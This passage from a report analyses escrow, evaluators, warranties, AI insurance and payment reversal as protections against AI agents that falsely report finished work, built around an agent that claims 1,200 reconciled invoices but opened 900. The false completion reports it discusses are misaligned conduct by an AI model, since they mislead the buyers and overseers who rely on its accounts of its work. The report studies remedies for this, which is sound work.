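2. Both sign an agreement that states the task, the fee, the test for acceptance, and the deadlines for delivery, claims and disputes. The system computes a digital fingerprint of the agreement, and every later step has to refer to it, so neither side can substitute different terms.
3. The buyer pays the fee into escrow.
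4. The agent submits the work, or evidence that it did the work.
5. The evaluator compares the submission with the agreement and records a pass or a fail.
6. The system releases the fee to the vendor after a pass and refunds it to the buyer after a fail.

The firm could use this for its invoices by requiring in the agreement that the transcript show all 1,200 files. An evaluator who checked the transcript would reject the job, and the firm would get its $200 back without suing or persuading anyone. If the agreement required only "reconciled books" and the evaluator read only the completion report, the vendor would get the $200.

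Other new payment systems for agents don't solve this problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, records that a user authorised an agent to make a purchase, which can settle a dispute about permission but doesn't show that anybody did the work. The payment protocol x402 lets software pay for services over the web, but Hua and colleagues point out that it has no escrow of its own. They designed their standard to work alongside both protocols.

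### Money the agent handles before anyone can check

Escrow protects the fee because the vendor has no access to it before the evaluation, but it cannot protect money that the agent needs to do the job, such as the funds for a trade. For those jobs the standard adds a separate track in which an underwriter charges a premium and may require collateral, which the vendor forfeits if the job fails in a way the policy covers.

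Hua and colleagues give the example of Andy, who wants to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars. Andy's assistant offers a $0.50 fee, the vendor's agent asks for $2, and they sign an agreement for $2. The assistant puts the $2 in escrow. The underwriter agrees to cover the $10 for a $0.20 premium if the vendor deposits $1 as collateral. Once Andy pays the premium and the vendor makes the deposit, the system releases the $10. The vendor's agent exchanges the money through a bank and submits the bank's receipt. If the evaluator finds that the receipt satisfies the agreement, the vendor receives its $2 fee and gets its $1 deposit back.

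Suppose the $10 disappears instead and the policy covers the whole amount. Andy gets the $2 fee back from escrow and $10 from the underwriter, so he loses only the $0.20 premium. The vendor loses its fee and its $1 deposit. The underwriter pays $10 and keeps the premium and the deposit, so it loses $8.80. At that premium, it avoids losing money overall only if no more than about 2.2% of jobs fail this way.

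Either side can decline the cover. If the vendor refuses to post collateral, for instance, Andy can cancel or sign a statement accepting the full risk. When an assistant agent acts for the buyer, releasing the money requires approval from the assistant and from either the human or the underwriter. An underwriter with a stake in the result can therefore approve payments in place of the human, who would otherwise have to approve every one.

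This example is unusually easy because the bank receipt comes from outside the vendor. If the only evidence were the agent's own report, and that report were false, an evaluator who believed it would release the fee and return the deposit. Andy would then have trouble claiming on the policy, since a claim depends on the evaluator's finding.

### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs to test the underwriting track. In each job, the agent needed some of the user's money before anyone could check its work. The amounts varied widely, with a median of about $55 and a mean of about $112. The chance that a job would fail and lose the money averaged 15%.

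For each job the simulated underwriter estimated the risk and set the collateral, asking for almost nothing on safe jobs and almost the full amount on risky ones. It then calculated the premium as follows:

premium = estimated chance of failure × (amount at risk − collateral) × (1 + margin)

If a $100 job had a 15% chance of failure and the vendor posted a $30 deposit, the premium would be $10.50 without a margin and $11.55 with a 10% margin. Simulated users estimated the vendor's reliability from 100 past jobs, with some random error, and bought cover when it looked cheaper than the expected loss. Vendors agreed to post small deposits 90% of the time and deposits equal to the full amount 10% of the time. When a vendor refused, the user went ahead uninsured half the time and cancelled otherwise.

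With no margin and perfect estimates of the risk, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 61%. With a margin of 100%, they chose it for only 12.6% of jobs, and the loss fell by 24%. The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt with no margin, $3,419 ahead with a margin of 10%, and $9,431 ahead with a margin of 60%.

Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs a margin to survive. This is probably true, but the $1,412 loss is weak evidence. A premium without a margin should break even on average when the estimates are perfect, so the loss was most likely bad luck in a single simulated run. The loss does show that an underwriter without reserves can fail through bad luck alone.

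Underestimating the risk was far more damaging. When the underwriter missed every sign of risk, its premiums fell to almost nothing, users chose cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended $67,483 in debt. Users' losses fell by as much as 91% in this part of the simulation, but in reality a bankrupt underwriter would have stopped paying claims. An underwriter covering false completion could also underestimate the risk, because nobody has good failure rates for most office work.

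The collateral rules also stopped some bad jobs from going ahead, because vendors refused to post large deposits and users then cancelled. This prevented 12–23% of failures across the margins that Hua and colleagues tested. Their results for an underwriter that misjudges the risk are inconsistent, because they describe a reduction of about 19% as the highest but report 40–42% for other settings.

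The simulation also overstates how much users save, because it counts a covered failure as costing the user nothing and leaves out the premiums. At a fair premium, users as a group pay for most of what the underwriter reimburses, so their own premiums fund much of the 61% reduction. Cover still helps a user who could not absorb a single large loss.

Hua and colleagues say they did not calibrate the simulation to real failure rates. For false completion, the larger limitation is that the simulation reveals the true outcome of every job as soon as it ends. No agent reports a failed job as done, no evaluator makes a mistake, and no loss stays hidden for 60 days. The simulation also leaves out jobs like bookkeeping, where the agent never holds the user's money. The results can help an underwriter choose its margin and collateral, but they can't show whether the standard would protect anyone from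 a false report.

Three of the paper's seven authors have commercial interests in this area. Two work at t54.ai, which hosts the standard's code, and one works at Virtuals, which runs an escrow system for agents.

### Agent escrow in use

Agents have used Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol to hire other agents for a large number of jobs, with payment held in escrow and an evaluator to approve the work. The protocol runs on Base, a blockchain built by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A blockchain is a shared public ledger, and programs stored on it, called smart contracts, can hold money and release it when certain conditions are met.

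RNWY's *Virtuals ACP Agent Rankings*, an outside count from the public ledger, found that 3,230,772 jobs had been created by March 2026, whether or not they were completed. Of the addresses involved, 27,441 had hired agents but only 2,091 had provided work, and a single address had taken on more than 1.38 million of the jobs, about 43%. *The Machine as Buyer* (Vaughn, 2026) says Virtuals itself reported 1.77 million completed jobs by February. Vaughn doubts that all of this activity is real trade, because Virtuals pays $1 million a month in incentives to agents that earn revenue, which makes it profitable to stage transactions.

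Agent escrow works technically and at scale, but these totals don't show that it protects buyers, because the number of completed jobs would also be high if evaluators approved everything. Assessing buyer protection would require data on how often evaluators rejected work, how often they were right, and what the buyers had ordered.

Four people, including three associated with Virtuals, have proposed *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a common standard for such contracts on Ethereum, the blockchain on which Base is built. It was still a draft in late November. The client puts the fee in escrow and the provider submits the work. A single evaluator, named at the start, then either completes the job, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client, and neither side can appeal the decision.

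If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client. On Upwork and Fiverr, the freelancer gets the money if the client doesn't respond. The Ethereum rule is much safer for a client who has no time to check, but a provider who did good work can lose its fee because an evaluator forgot about the job.

The refund isn't automatic, however. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), which tested the draft's reference contract, notes that an evaluator can still approve the job after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund yet. A client who relies on the deadline therefore has to remember to claim the refund.

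The draft also describes an optional add-on for jobs in which an agent exchanges one digital currency for another. The provider receives the client's money to be exchanged when the job starts, and must deposit the converted currency before submitting the work. If the evaluator rejects the job, the client gets the service fee back and the provider gets its deposit back. The draft describes no step for returning the client's original money, so the escrow does not cover the whole amount. A client could add such a step or hire an underwriter.

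### Who decides whether the work is done

Crapis and colleagues let the parties choose almost anyone as evaluator, including the client, another agent or a program. They warn that a malicious evaluator can complete or reject jobs arbitrarily.

A client who is also the evaluator can refuse to pay for good work, so providers may want someone else to evaluate it. Having the client evaluate the work also gives little protection against false completion. The accounting firm believed the report that the agent had reconciled all 1,200 invoices, so it would have approved the job.

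The way an outside evaluator is paid can bias its decision. In the draft's reference code, the evaluator receives a share of the fee if it marks a job complete and nothing if it rejects the job. If the share were 5%, an evaluator of the invoice job would earn $10 by approving it and $0 by reporting the 300 missing invoices. An honest evaluator might still reject the work, but buyers shouldn't have to depend on the evaluator's honesty.

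Developers in the *ERC-8183* discussion forum ran a trial in which evaluators were paid whichever way they decided. Evaluators had to put down a deposit, and the system assigned them to jobs automatically, which made it harder for a provider to choose a friendly one. The developers first paid evaluators a percentage of each job's price, but later switched to a fixed fee per evaluation because a percentage of a small job was too little. The trial ran on a test network, so it can't show how people would behave with real money at stake.

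On one job in the trial, an evaluator recorded that its confidence was insufficient and then marked the job complete. The standard gives evaluators no way to abstain, and an evaluator that let the deadline pass there could lose part of its deposit. A contract could let evaluators answer "undecided" and send those jobs to another evaluator or to a person.

Fixed fees don't prevent bribery. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) also warns that one owner may secretly run both the provider and the evaluator, or register many evaluators to raise the odds that the system picks one. For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend choosing evaluators by reputation and suggest ERC-8004, a related Ethereum standard for identifying and rating agents.

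Those ratings are currently close to worthless. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the standard's use on three networks up to May 13, 2026, and found that at least 98.7% of the ratings on each network came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task. On Base, one fake top rating, costing about a quarter of a cent, was enough to push a typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. The standard also provides for a register of independent checks on agents' work, which would be more useful to someone choosing an evaluator, but the researchers found no confirmed live version of it.

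A program can replace the evaluator when the right answer can be computed. In the tests of the Ethereum draft mentioned earlier, agents had to calculate the digital fingerprint of a document, and a smart contract recalculated it before paying. This needed about 3 to 21 times as much computation on the blockchain as recording an evaluator's approval. For most office work, though, recomputing the answer would mean doing the whole job again.

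Checking a sample is more realistic for the invoices. Suppose an evaluator with access to a reliable transcript picks ten invoices at random and spends two minutes on each. At $60 an hour, this costs $20, a tenth of the monthly fee, and the evaluator would have about a 94% chance of catching an agent that had skipped a quarter of the invoices. If the firm learned of the gap before its client paid any bills twice, the check could save $40,000. It would be worth the $20 if at least one in about 1,900 jobs would otherwise end in such a loss. The evaluator would usually miss a false report that concealed only a few skipped invoices.

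More elaborate systems for deciding disputes are in development. In October 2026, the CEO of Circle, a company that issues digital dollars, described a plan for AI and human jurors or arbitrators to decide together whether to release payment for disputed work. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) notes that the CEO did not describe the system as live. Appeals would correct some of the evaluators' errors but would do little for a buyer who does not know there is anything to dispute.

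### The invoice example in escrow

Suppose the accounting firm puts its $200 in escrow before the agent starts. The result depends mainly on when someone discovers that 300 invoices are missing. The column for other losses includes the $3,000 for redoing the work.

| When someone finds the gap | Fee returned | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| At evaluation, before the client relies on the books | $200 | $3,000 |
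| On day 60, with the fee still in escrow | $200 | $43,000 |
| On day 60, after the fee was released | $0 | $43,000 |

Getting the fee back on day 60 would cover less than 0.5% of the other losses. The first row differs so much from the others because of the evaluation rather than the refund. The firm would save the same $40,000 if it paid the vendor in advance and had someone check ten invoices on the day of delivery. Escrow is still useful because it gives the parties a reason to arrange that check, and because a vendor that expects a check may add a program that counts the invoices itself.

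Most inspection periods are too short to help once a false report has passed the evaluation. Intercom waits one day before it counts silence as a resolution, Zendesk waits three, and Upwork releases a freelancer's money after 14 days. These periods would have to be several times longer to cover the 60 days in the example, which would also delay vendors' payment for every honest job.

The vendor could put up collateral for the whole loss instead. If it deposited $43,000 for 60 days and its capital cost 10% a year, the deposit would cost it about $707, more than three times its fee for the job. An underwriter that covers thousands of jobs needs much less capital for each, since only a few will fail at once. But under the Agentic Risk Standard, the firm could not buy that cover for its invoices, because the bookkeeping agent never handles the client's money.

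## Vendor warranties and the insurance behind them

Escrow can return a $200 fee, but it does little to cover the $40,000 loss. The vendor would bear that loss only if it had promised in advance to pay for the consequences of a false report and had the money to do so. A performance warranty can contain such a promise. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI products since 2018 and now also covers vendors' warranties, according to its *aiSure* web page. Most vendors still disclaim responsibility for results, but some use an insured warranty to win over cautious buyers.

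### The parts of a performance warranty

A warranty's value depends on seven terms. The table sets them out for two warranties that the bookkeeping vendor might offer, with invented figures.

| Term | Average-accuracy warranty | Completion-report warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The agent handles at least 95% of invoices correctly | Each report truthfully lists the invoices the agent opened and those it did not |
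| Measure | Errors as a share of the customer's invoices over a year | The report compared with the transcript |
| Trigger | The share handled correctly falls below 95% | One false report |
| Remedy | A partial refund of fees | The cost of having someone else redo the work, plus losses from relying on the report |
| Cap | $2,400 | $20,000 per report |
| Duration | The subscription year | 12 months after each report |
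| Exclusions | Unreadable invoices | Losses that arise after the customer learns of the gap |

The average-accuracy warranty would probably pay nothing in the invoice example. The agent skipped 300 invoices, a quarter of that month's total, but the firm sends 14,400 a year. If the agent handled the rest correctly, its accuracy for the year would be 97.9%. Its accuracy for that month alone would be 75% at best, which would put the vendor in breach, so the measuring period can matter as much as the percentage. If the vendor averaged its results over a thousand customers, the 300 invoices would hardly affect the figure.

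The completion-report warranty would pay because the agent reported 1,200 invoices but opened only 900. If the firm could link the duplicates to the skipped invoices, it would receive $20,000 and bear the other $23,000 of its loss.

This warranty covers false reports, not bad work. The vendor would owe nothing if the agent had opened all 1,200 invoices and overlooked the duplicates, or if it had opened only 900 and said so. The warranty has to require a list of unopened invoices, since otherwise the vendor could avoid a breach by having its agent report less.

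At least one vendor, Barker, already guarantees individual results. It uses AI to value luxury goods that lenders accept as collateral, and pays the difference if a valuation is wrong. Munich Re covers what Barker owes under that warranty. Insurers can therefore support guarantees on single outputs, at least when each output is easy to check, such as a count of opened invoices.

### What a warranty tells the buyer

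A warranty can also help a buyer judge an agent before anything goes wrong. If a vendor promises to pay $20,000 whenever a false report causes a loss, and each customer runs one job a month, the promise costs the vendor $20 a month per customer when 0.1% of jobs cause such a loss and $360 when 1.8% do. A reliable vendor can afford a promise that an unreliable one can't, so buyers can treat the promise as a sign of quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, credits this signalling argument to the economist Michael Spence. Grossman's own argument is about what buyers should conclude when a seller offers less than full cover.

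In Grossman's model, a product either works or fails, and only the seller knows how likely it is to fail. A full warranty pays the buyer the difference in value between a working product and a failed one, so the buyer is equally well off either way and doesn't need to know how reliable the product is.

Suppose a vendor offers to lower its price by $50 a month if the buyer accepts $10,000 less cover. A vendor with a 0.1% failure rate would save $10 a month in payouts, so the offer would leave it $40 worse off. A vendor with a 1.8% rate would save $180 and come out $130 ahead. A buyer who receives this offer should conclude that the vendor is unreliable and refuse, because a $50 discount doesn't make up for an expected loss of $180. Grossman uses similar reasoning to show that even a monopolist with no reputation to protect would offer full cover.

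Nearly all AI vendors sell their agents "as is", and the agents differ widely, so these terms alone don't show that an agent is poor. They would in Grossman's model, but several of its assumptions fail here. The model assumes that the seller knows its failure rate, that failures are easy to observe, and that buyers draw conclusions from the warranty. An AI vendor may have no good figures on how often its agent fails at bookkeeping, a false completion may stay hidden without the transcript, and many buyers click "accept" without reading the warranty.

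A faulty update to an agent can cause many failures at once, which undermines another of the model's assumptions, that a seller with many customers can predict its average payout. If 5% of a vendor's 1,000 customers each had a $20,000 claim in the same month, the vendor would owe $1 million against $200,000 of monthly revenue. A small vendor might then be unable to honor its warranty, which is a good reason to have an insurer behind it.

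Adding an insurer can weaken the signal, though. Grossman notes that insurance from an outside company reflects a seller's quality only if the insurer knows that quality and prices accordingly. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance*, a sales page from a company that arranges AI insurance, calls its insured warranty a "credible, third-party-backed signal". That is true only to the extent that Armilla turns away unreliable products or charges more for them. If every vendor could buy the same warranty at the same price, buyers could not learn anything about a product's quality from its warranty.

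### Carelessness on both sides

*Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) explains why real warranties insure buyers only partly. When a product's performance depends on both the seller's work and the buyer's, a generous warranty gives the seller a reason to build a better product but gives the buyer less reason to take care of it.

If the loss were fully covered, the accounting firm would have little reason to spend $20 checking ten random invoices, even though the check would expose the gap about 94% of the time. If one job in 200 would end in a loss without the check, the check is worth its cost to the firm only when the firm bears at least $4,300 of that loss. The $20,000 cap leaves the firm bearing $23,000, so it still has a strong reason to check.

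*An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) uses the same conflict to explain why warranty cover usually shrinks over time and ends long before the product wears out. This explanation fits a car better than a completion report. A careless driver can cause a breakdown, but the accounting firm's carelessness after delivery can't make a true report false. It can only increase the loss from a false one. A vendor could therefore offer a long warranty and control the buyer's carelessness in other ways, such as requiring the ten-invoice check and prompt notice of any problem.

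### Insurance on sale in 2025 and 2026

An insurer can cover the vendor's promise or the deployer's own losses and liabilities. Munich Re offers both. In February 2026, it joined the specialist insurer Mosaic to offer vendors cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the insurers pay when a model misses defined performance standards. They settle claims based on the model's measured performance, without a long investigation.

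One false completion would trigger this cover only if the agreed standard counted it. With a standard of 95% average accuracy, the insurers would pay nothing for the 300 skipped invoices. They might pay if the standard instead required a minimum share of completion reports to match the transcript, and the agent fell below it. Any payment would go to the vendor, and the accounting firm would benefit only if the vendor's warranty entitled it to a share.

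Armilla sells a similar insured warranty, which pays for the remedy when an AI product misses a threshold in the vendor's contract. It also sells liability insurance, which pays legal costs and damages when someone sues the insured company over an AI failure. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla has republished, reports that a single mistake would not trigger the liability cover. The insurer would have to find that the AI had performed below initial expectations, for example by giving correct answers 85% of the time after starting at 95%.

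On those terms, the accounting firm could not claim for one false report. It also couldn't claim if the agent had misreported one job in seven from the start, because that error rate would be the expected one. Other descriptions of Armilla's cover are broader. Chaucer, its insurer at Lloyd's of London, lists hallucinations as well as declining performance, and FF News reports that an updated policy covers third parties' financial losses from inaccurate output. The firm would need to check whether its own policy still required a fall in performance. If it didn't, Armilla's insurers could pay the client's claim on the firm's behalf.

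The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a safety standard called AIUC-1 and audits in which testers try to make an agent fail. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that AIUC's policies cover vendors and their customers when an agent causes harm, such as when a finance assistant gives wrong tax information, and that premiums reflect how safe the agent is. A false reconciliation report is similar enough that it could trigger payment to whichever company held the policy.

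The standard's controls are less clearly suited to catching false claims of completed work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC staff, describes the standard's safeguards against hallucination, including filters that check whether source material supports an answer. Such a filter might catch an invented invoice total but miss a false claim that the agent had opened the invoice.

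Cowbell's policy, launched in November 2026 for small and medium-sized US businesses, comes closest to the invoice example. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that the policy's triggers include inaccurate output and an agent's failure to stay within established controls. The policy covers the business that uses the agent, both for its own losses and for claims by others. In one of Cowbell's own scenarios, a bookkeeping agent files tax returns with outdated rates, and the clients sue the bookkeeping firm over penalties and interest.

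A false report that all 1,200 invoices had been reconciled is inaccurate output, so it would probably trigger payment to the accounting firm. The firm would still need to check whether the policy covers a client's lost $40,000, because the liability claims that Bacudo lists are for discrimination, infringement, injury and property damage, although the tax scenario involves a purely financial loss. Cowbell also sells the policy on a non-admitted basis, which usually means that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

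### Exclusions in ordinary policies

The accounting firm may already have insurance that covers the loss. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when a client loses money through a firm's negligent work. If an older policy doesn't mention AI, the firm could argue that it covers careless bookkeeping whatever tool was used. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such "silent" policies.

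Insurers are starting to remove coverage for AI-related losses. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability insurance in January 2026. Trout and colleagues report that insurers including W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and that US regulators have so far approved over 80% of such forms. The standard exclusion concerns bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*), so it would make little difference to a client's purely financial loss.

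Exclusions in professional liability policies matter much more to the accounting firm. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis that these insurers moved during 2025 from policies that didn't mention AI towards either explicit AI cover or absolute exclusions. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warned in November that exclusions were spreading through both kinds of policy and that most customers hadn't checked theirs.

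Some insurers limit AI cover instead of excluding it. In the article republished by Armilla, a broker describes a technology liability policy that covers up to $5 million but might pay only $25,000 for AI-related claims. With that limit, the firm would have to pay at least $15,000 of its client's $40,000 loss itself.

Other insurers are moving the opposite way. The cyber insurer Coalition announced wording that confirms and expands its AI cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026). Rosanes reports that the insurer CFC has added explicit AI cover to several of its policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some people in the industry consider the warnings about silent cover overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC does have an interest in selling such products,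 but insurers have in fact filed exclusions.

Even specialist AI policies may exclude the cause of a false completion. Three companies supply the models for over 80% of business use, so one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. To limit that risk, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations. In the invoice example, the developer's model wrote the false report, but the vendor had no program to count the invoices. The insurer would blame the model, and the vendor would blame its own missing check to get the claim paid.

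Trout and colleagues suggest settling such disputes by running the same prompts on the model without the vendor's software and checking whether the vendor's instructions put inappropriate pressure on the model. They acknowledge that few claims would be large enough to justify this work. A $20,000 claim probably wouldn't be, so the result could depend on the exclusion's wording and on who bears the burden of proof.

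### What the cover would cost

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each month that the insurer has to pay $20,000 under the completion-report warranty. The expected payout is $100 a month. Adding 40% for the insurer's expenses, profit and uncertainty would bring the premium to $140. If the vendor passed the full premium on to the customer, its $200-a-month agent would cost $340 a month.

The table shows the monthly premium at three loss rates, with the same loading for each. The lowest and highest loss rates are Transluce's two rates of severe overselling in coding sessions, treated as if every case led to a claim.

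| Monthly chance of a claim | Premium for $20,000 of cover | Premium for $43,000 of cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $28 | $60 |
| 0.5% | $140 | $301 |
| 1.8% | $504 | $1,084 |

A vendor could include $20,000 of cover for a modest price increase at the lowest rate, but at the highest rate the cover would cost more than twice as much as the agent. The loading matters much less than the loss rate.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers start with the same calculation, multiplying the cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent. Insurers would then adjust for the agent's design, its industry and the risk of many claims at once. Past incidents, including similar human mistakes, can help estimate the cost. They suggest estimating the probability by testing the agent on realistic jobs until there is enough claims history. Their formula expresses profit as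 a share of the premium, so an expected payout of $100 and a 40% profit margin would give a premium of about $167, not $140.

The firm would pay $1,680 a year for cover that pays out $1,200 on average. This makes sense for a small firm that a $20,000 loss could put out of business. A large firm with hundreds of clients might prefer to bear the risk and save the loading.

### Whether insurance makes the vendor more careful

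An insured vendor may care less about false reports because its insurer pays for them. Suppose a program that counts opened invoices would cost the vendor $10 a month per customer and cut the chance of a claim from 0.5% to 0.25%. The table shows how much the program would save the vendor, ignoring any customers it might otherwise lose.

| Vendor's position | Monthly saving | Is the program worth $10? |
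|---|---|---|
| Standard terms, with liability capped at $2,400 | $6 at most | No |
| Uninsured $20,000 warranty | $50 | Yes |
| Insured warranty, fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Insured warranty, fixed premium, vendor pays the first $5,000 of each claim | $12.50 | Yes, barely |
| Insured warranty, premium that falls with the risk | $70 | Yes |

Insurance with a fixed premium removes the vendor's reason to add the program. But if the premium falls with the risk, the vendor has a stronger reason to add it than if it had no insurance, because it also saves on the insurer's loading. This assumes that the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the premium to match. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A 25% discount on the $140 premium would save the vendor $35, still enough to pay for the program.

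The insurer could base the premium on past claims. A vendor with 1,000 customers and a 0.5% monthly claim rate per customer would have about 60 claims a year. Halving the rate would reduce that to about 30, a difference the insurer could easily see. An insurer would learn almost nothing from one accounting firm's claims, because the firm would have a 94% chance of a claim-free year at the higher rate and a 97% chance at the lower. Policies sold to individual deployers, like Cowbell's, would therefore cost less for a better agent only if the insurer pooled claims by product.

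Lessons from claims can also take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, Trout and colleagues warn, and by then the vendor may have changed models. Audits are faster. AIUC's standard requires performance tests every quarter, and the insurance start-up Harbor promises to reassess an agent whenever its model, tools or data change, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges from Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). Cowbell considers how well a business monitors its agents, which could encourage the accounting firm to check transcripts. These audits would improve completion reports only if they tested those reports, for example with file-review jobs like those of Smyth and colleagues.

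Harbor argues that insurers have a strong incentive to measure risk rigorously because they pay for the losses. This is plausible, but insurers also compete for customers, and one that demands fewer tests may win more business. Trout and colleagues expect competition to push insurers towards lax checks unless they coordinate. Insurers can also refuse bad risks. Armilla tests models before covering them and avoids covering medical diagnosis and mental health uses, according to The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?*. Refusing cover protects the insurer, but it pushes the vendor to improve the agent only if the vendor needs cover to sell it.

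Older kinds of insurance provide some evidence that insurers can reduce harm. From the 1980s, US anaesthetists studied insurers' closed malpractice claims to find safer practices, and doctors who adopted them had their premiums cut by 15–25%. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues cite this as a success for insurance, though better drugs and equipment probably contributed too.

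The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. A survey of German businesses found that insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But more careful companies may have been more likely to buy insurance or qualify for it. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because insurance money can encourage criminals. False completion doesn't have that problem, since no outside criminal profits from it.

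### Claims so far

No insurer appears to have published how much it has paid under AI policies, or how many claims involved false completion. Trout and colleagues say that data on the cost of AI incidents is scarce and that public incident databases rarely give exact amounts. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered AI-related losses. The survey figure doesn't show what share of customers had losses, because each professional may have hundreds of customers.

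AIUC has also compared public reports of AI incidents with AI use. Reported incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so reported incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The figures also mix many kinds of harm and omit undiscovered false reports by agents.

Cyber insurers publish more data because US regulators require separate figures for cyber policies. Trout and colleagues want the same for AI insurance, including the number of policies, total premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims. Those figures would help show whether AI cover is overpriced. To price warranties on completion reports, however, insurers would also need to record which claims began with a false report and how long each false report went undiscovered.

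## Taking payment back: clawback, retention and chargeback

A buyer has usually paid by the time it discovers a false completion report, and few vendors offer an insured warranty, but the buyer may still be able to undo the payment. Under retention, the buyer holds back part of the price for a period after acceptance. Clawback obliges the vendor to return money it has received. In a chargeback, the buyer's card issuer reverses the payment. Like escrow, these remedies mostly concern the price, not the $40,000 of duplicate payments. They differ most when the vendor has closed or spent the money.

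### Retention

Building clients commonly keep back part of each payment, around 3–5% in Britain and 5–10% in the United States. A British client normally releases half of this money when the building is ready for use and the rest after a defects period, often twelve months. If a fault appears before then and the contractor doesn't fix it, the client can use the money still held to pay another builder to do so.

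The accounting firm could similarly keep 10% of each monthly fee for a year. It would hold about $40 by day 60 and $240 after a year, or 8% of the cost of redoing the reconciliation. The sum is small, but the firm already has it. If the vendor has closed, the firm can usually set its loss against what it owes, while a buyer who paid in full has to claim alongside the other creditors.

Retention instead exposes the vendor to the buyer's insolvency. When the British construction group Carillion collapsed in 2018, subcontractors lost retention money it held. The UK government consulted in 2025 on banning retention clauses or making clients protect the money. An AI vendor would have the more ordinary problem of collecting $20 at a time from thousands of customers, some of whom would probably never pay.

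### Clawback

A clawback clause has to define what entitles the buyer to its money back. A clause that applies whenever the transcript shows fewer opened invoices than the agent reported leaves much less to argue about than one that refers to "unsatisfactory work". The parties can choose any clawback period. Intercom's removal of charges when a customer returns to the conversation is a mild form of clawback.

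A refund is hard for the firm to collect because the vendor already has the money. If the vendor has spent the fee but is still trading, the firm may be able to deduct the refund from the vendor's next bill, provided the contract allows this and the firm hasn't already cancelled. If the vendor has closed, the firm has an unsecured claim in the insolvency, which often pays little or nothing.

### Chargeback

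To start a chargeback, the buyer disputes the charge with the bank that issued its card. That bank sends the dispute through the card network to the vendor's bank, which takes the money from the vendor's account. The vendor can contest the dispute with evidence, and if neither side concedes, the network decides.

The complaint has to fit one of the network's listed grounds, such as a service the vendor didn't provide or one that didn't match its description. Buyers usually have 120 days. If the vendor never provided the service, Visa can count the 120 days from the day the buyer learned it wouldn't arrive, up to 540 days after the payment. Day 60 in the invoice example falls well within these limits.

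The firm could still lose, because the vendor would submit the completion report as evidence that it did the work, and a bank employee handling a $200 dispute is unlikely to read a long transcript. A one-page comparison of the invoices supplied and the invoices opened would give the firm a better chance.

A chargeback is the most useful of these remedies against a vendor that has disappeared, because the vendor's bank generally has to cover the refund. Banks therefore often use retention to protect themselves, holding a reserve from merchants they consider risky, for example 10% of card sales for six months.

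The Fair Credit Billing Act also gives US consumers the right to dispute a charge within 60 days of the statement that first shows it, including a charge for services that the seller did not deliver as agreed. But the official commentary on the rules excludes disputes about the quality of services the consumer has accepted, so a consumer who accepts work because of a convincing false report could lose this right. The right also doesn't generally cover business purchases, so the accounting firm has to rely on the network's rules.

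Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 gives British consumers, but not limited companies, a much stronger right. It makes a credit card company share the supplier's liability for breach of contract or misrepresentation when an item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. Consumers can claim for losses beyond the price. Someone who paid £150 for an agent that falsely reported filing a tax return could in principle claim the resulting penalty from the card company, subject to any valid limits in the vendor's terms.

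| | Retention | Clawback | Card chargeback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fault found before release | The event named in the contract | A ground on the network's list |
| Usual period | Often 12 months in building | Whatever the parties agree | 120 days, sometimes longer |
| If the vendor has closed | The buyer keeps what it holds | The buyer joins the creditors | The vendor's bank generally pays |
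| Recoverable fee for the month in the example | $20 at 10% | $200 | $200 |

### How long the period should last

A deadline protects only buyers who discover the problem in time. Suppose the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so that a false report still undiscovered today has the same chance of being discovered tomorrow no matter how old it is. The share discovered within T days is then 1 − e^(−T/60).

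The table compares this with a case that has the same average. In that case, half of the false reports are easy to spot and take 10 days on average, and the other half take 110 days.

| Period after the report | All average 60 days | Half average 10 days, half 110 |
|---|---|---|
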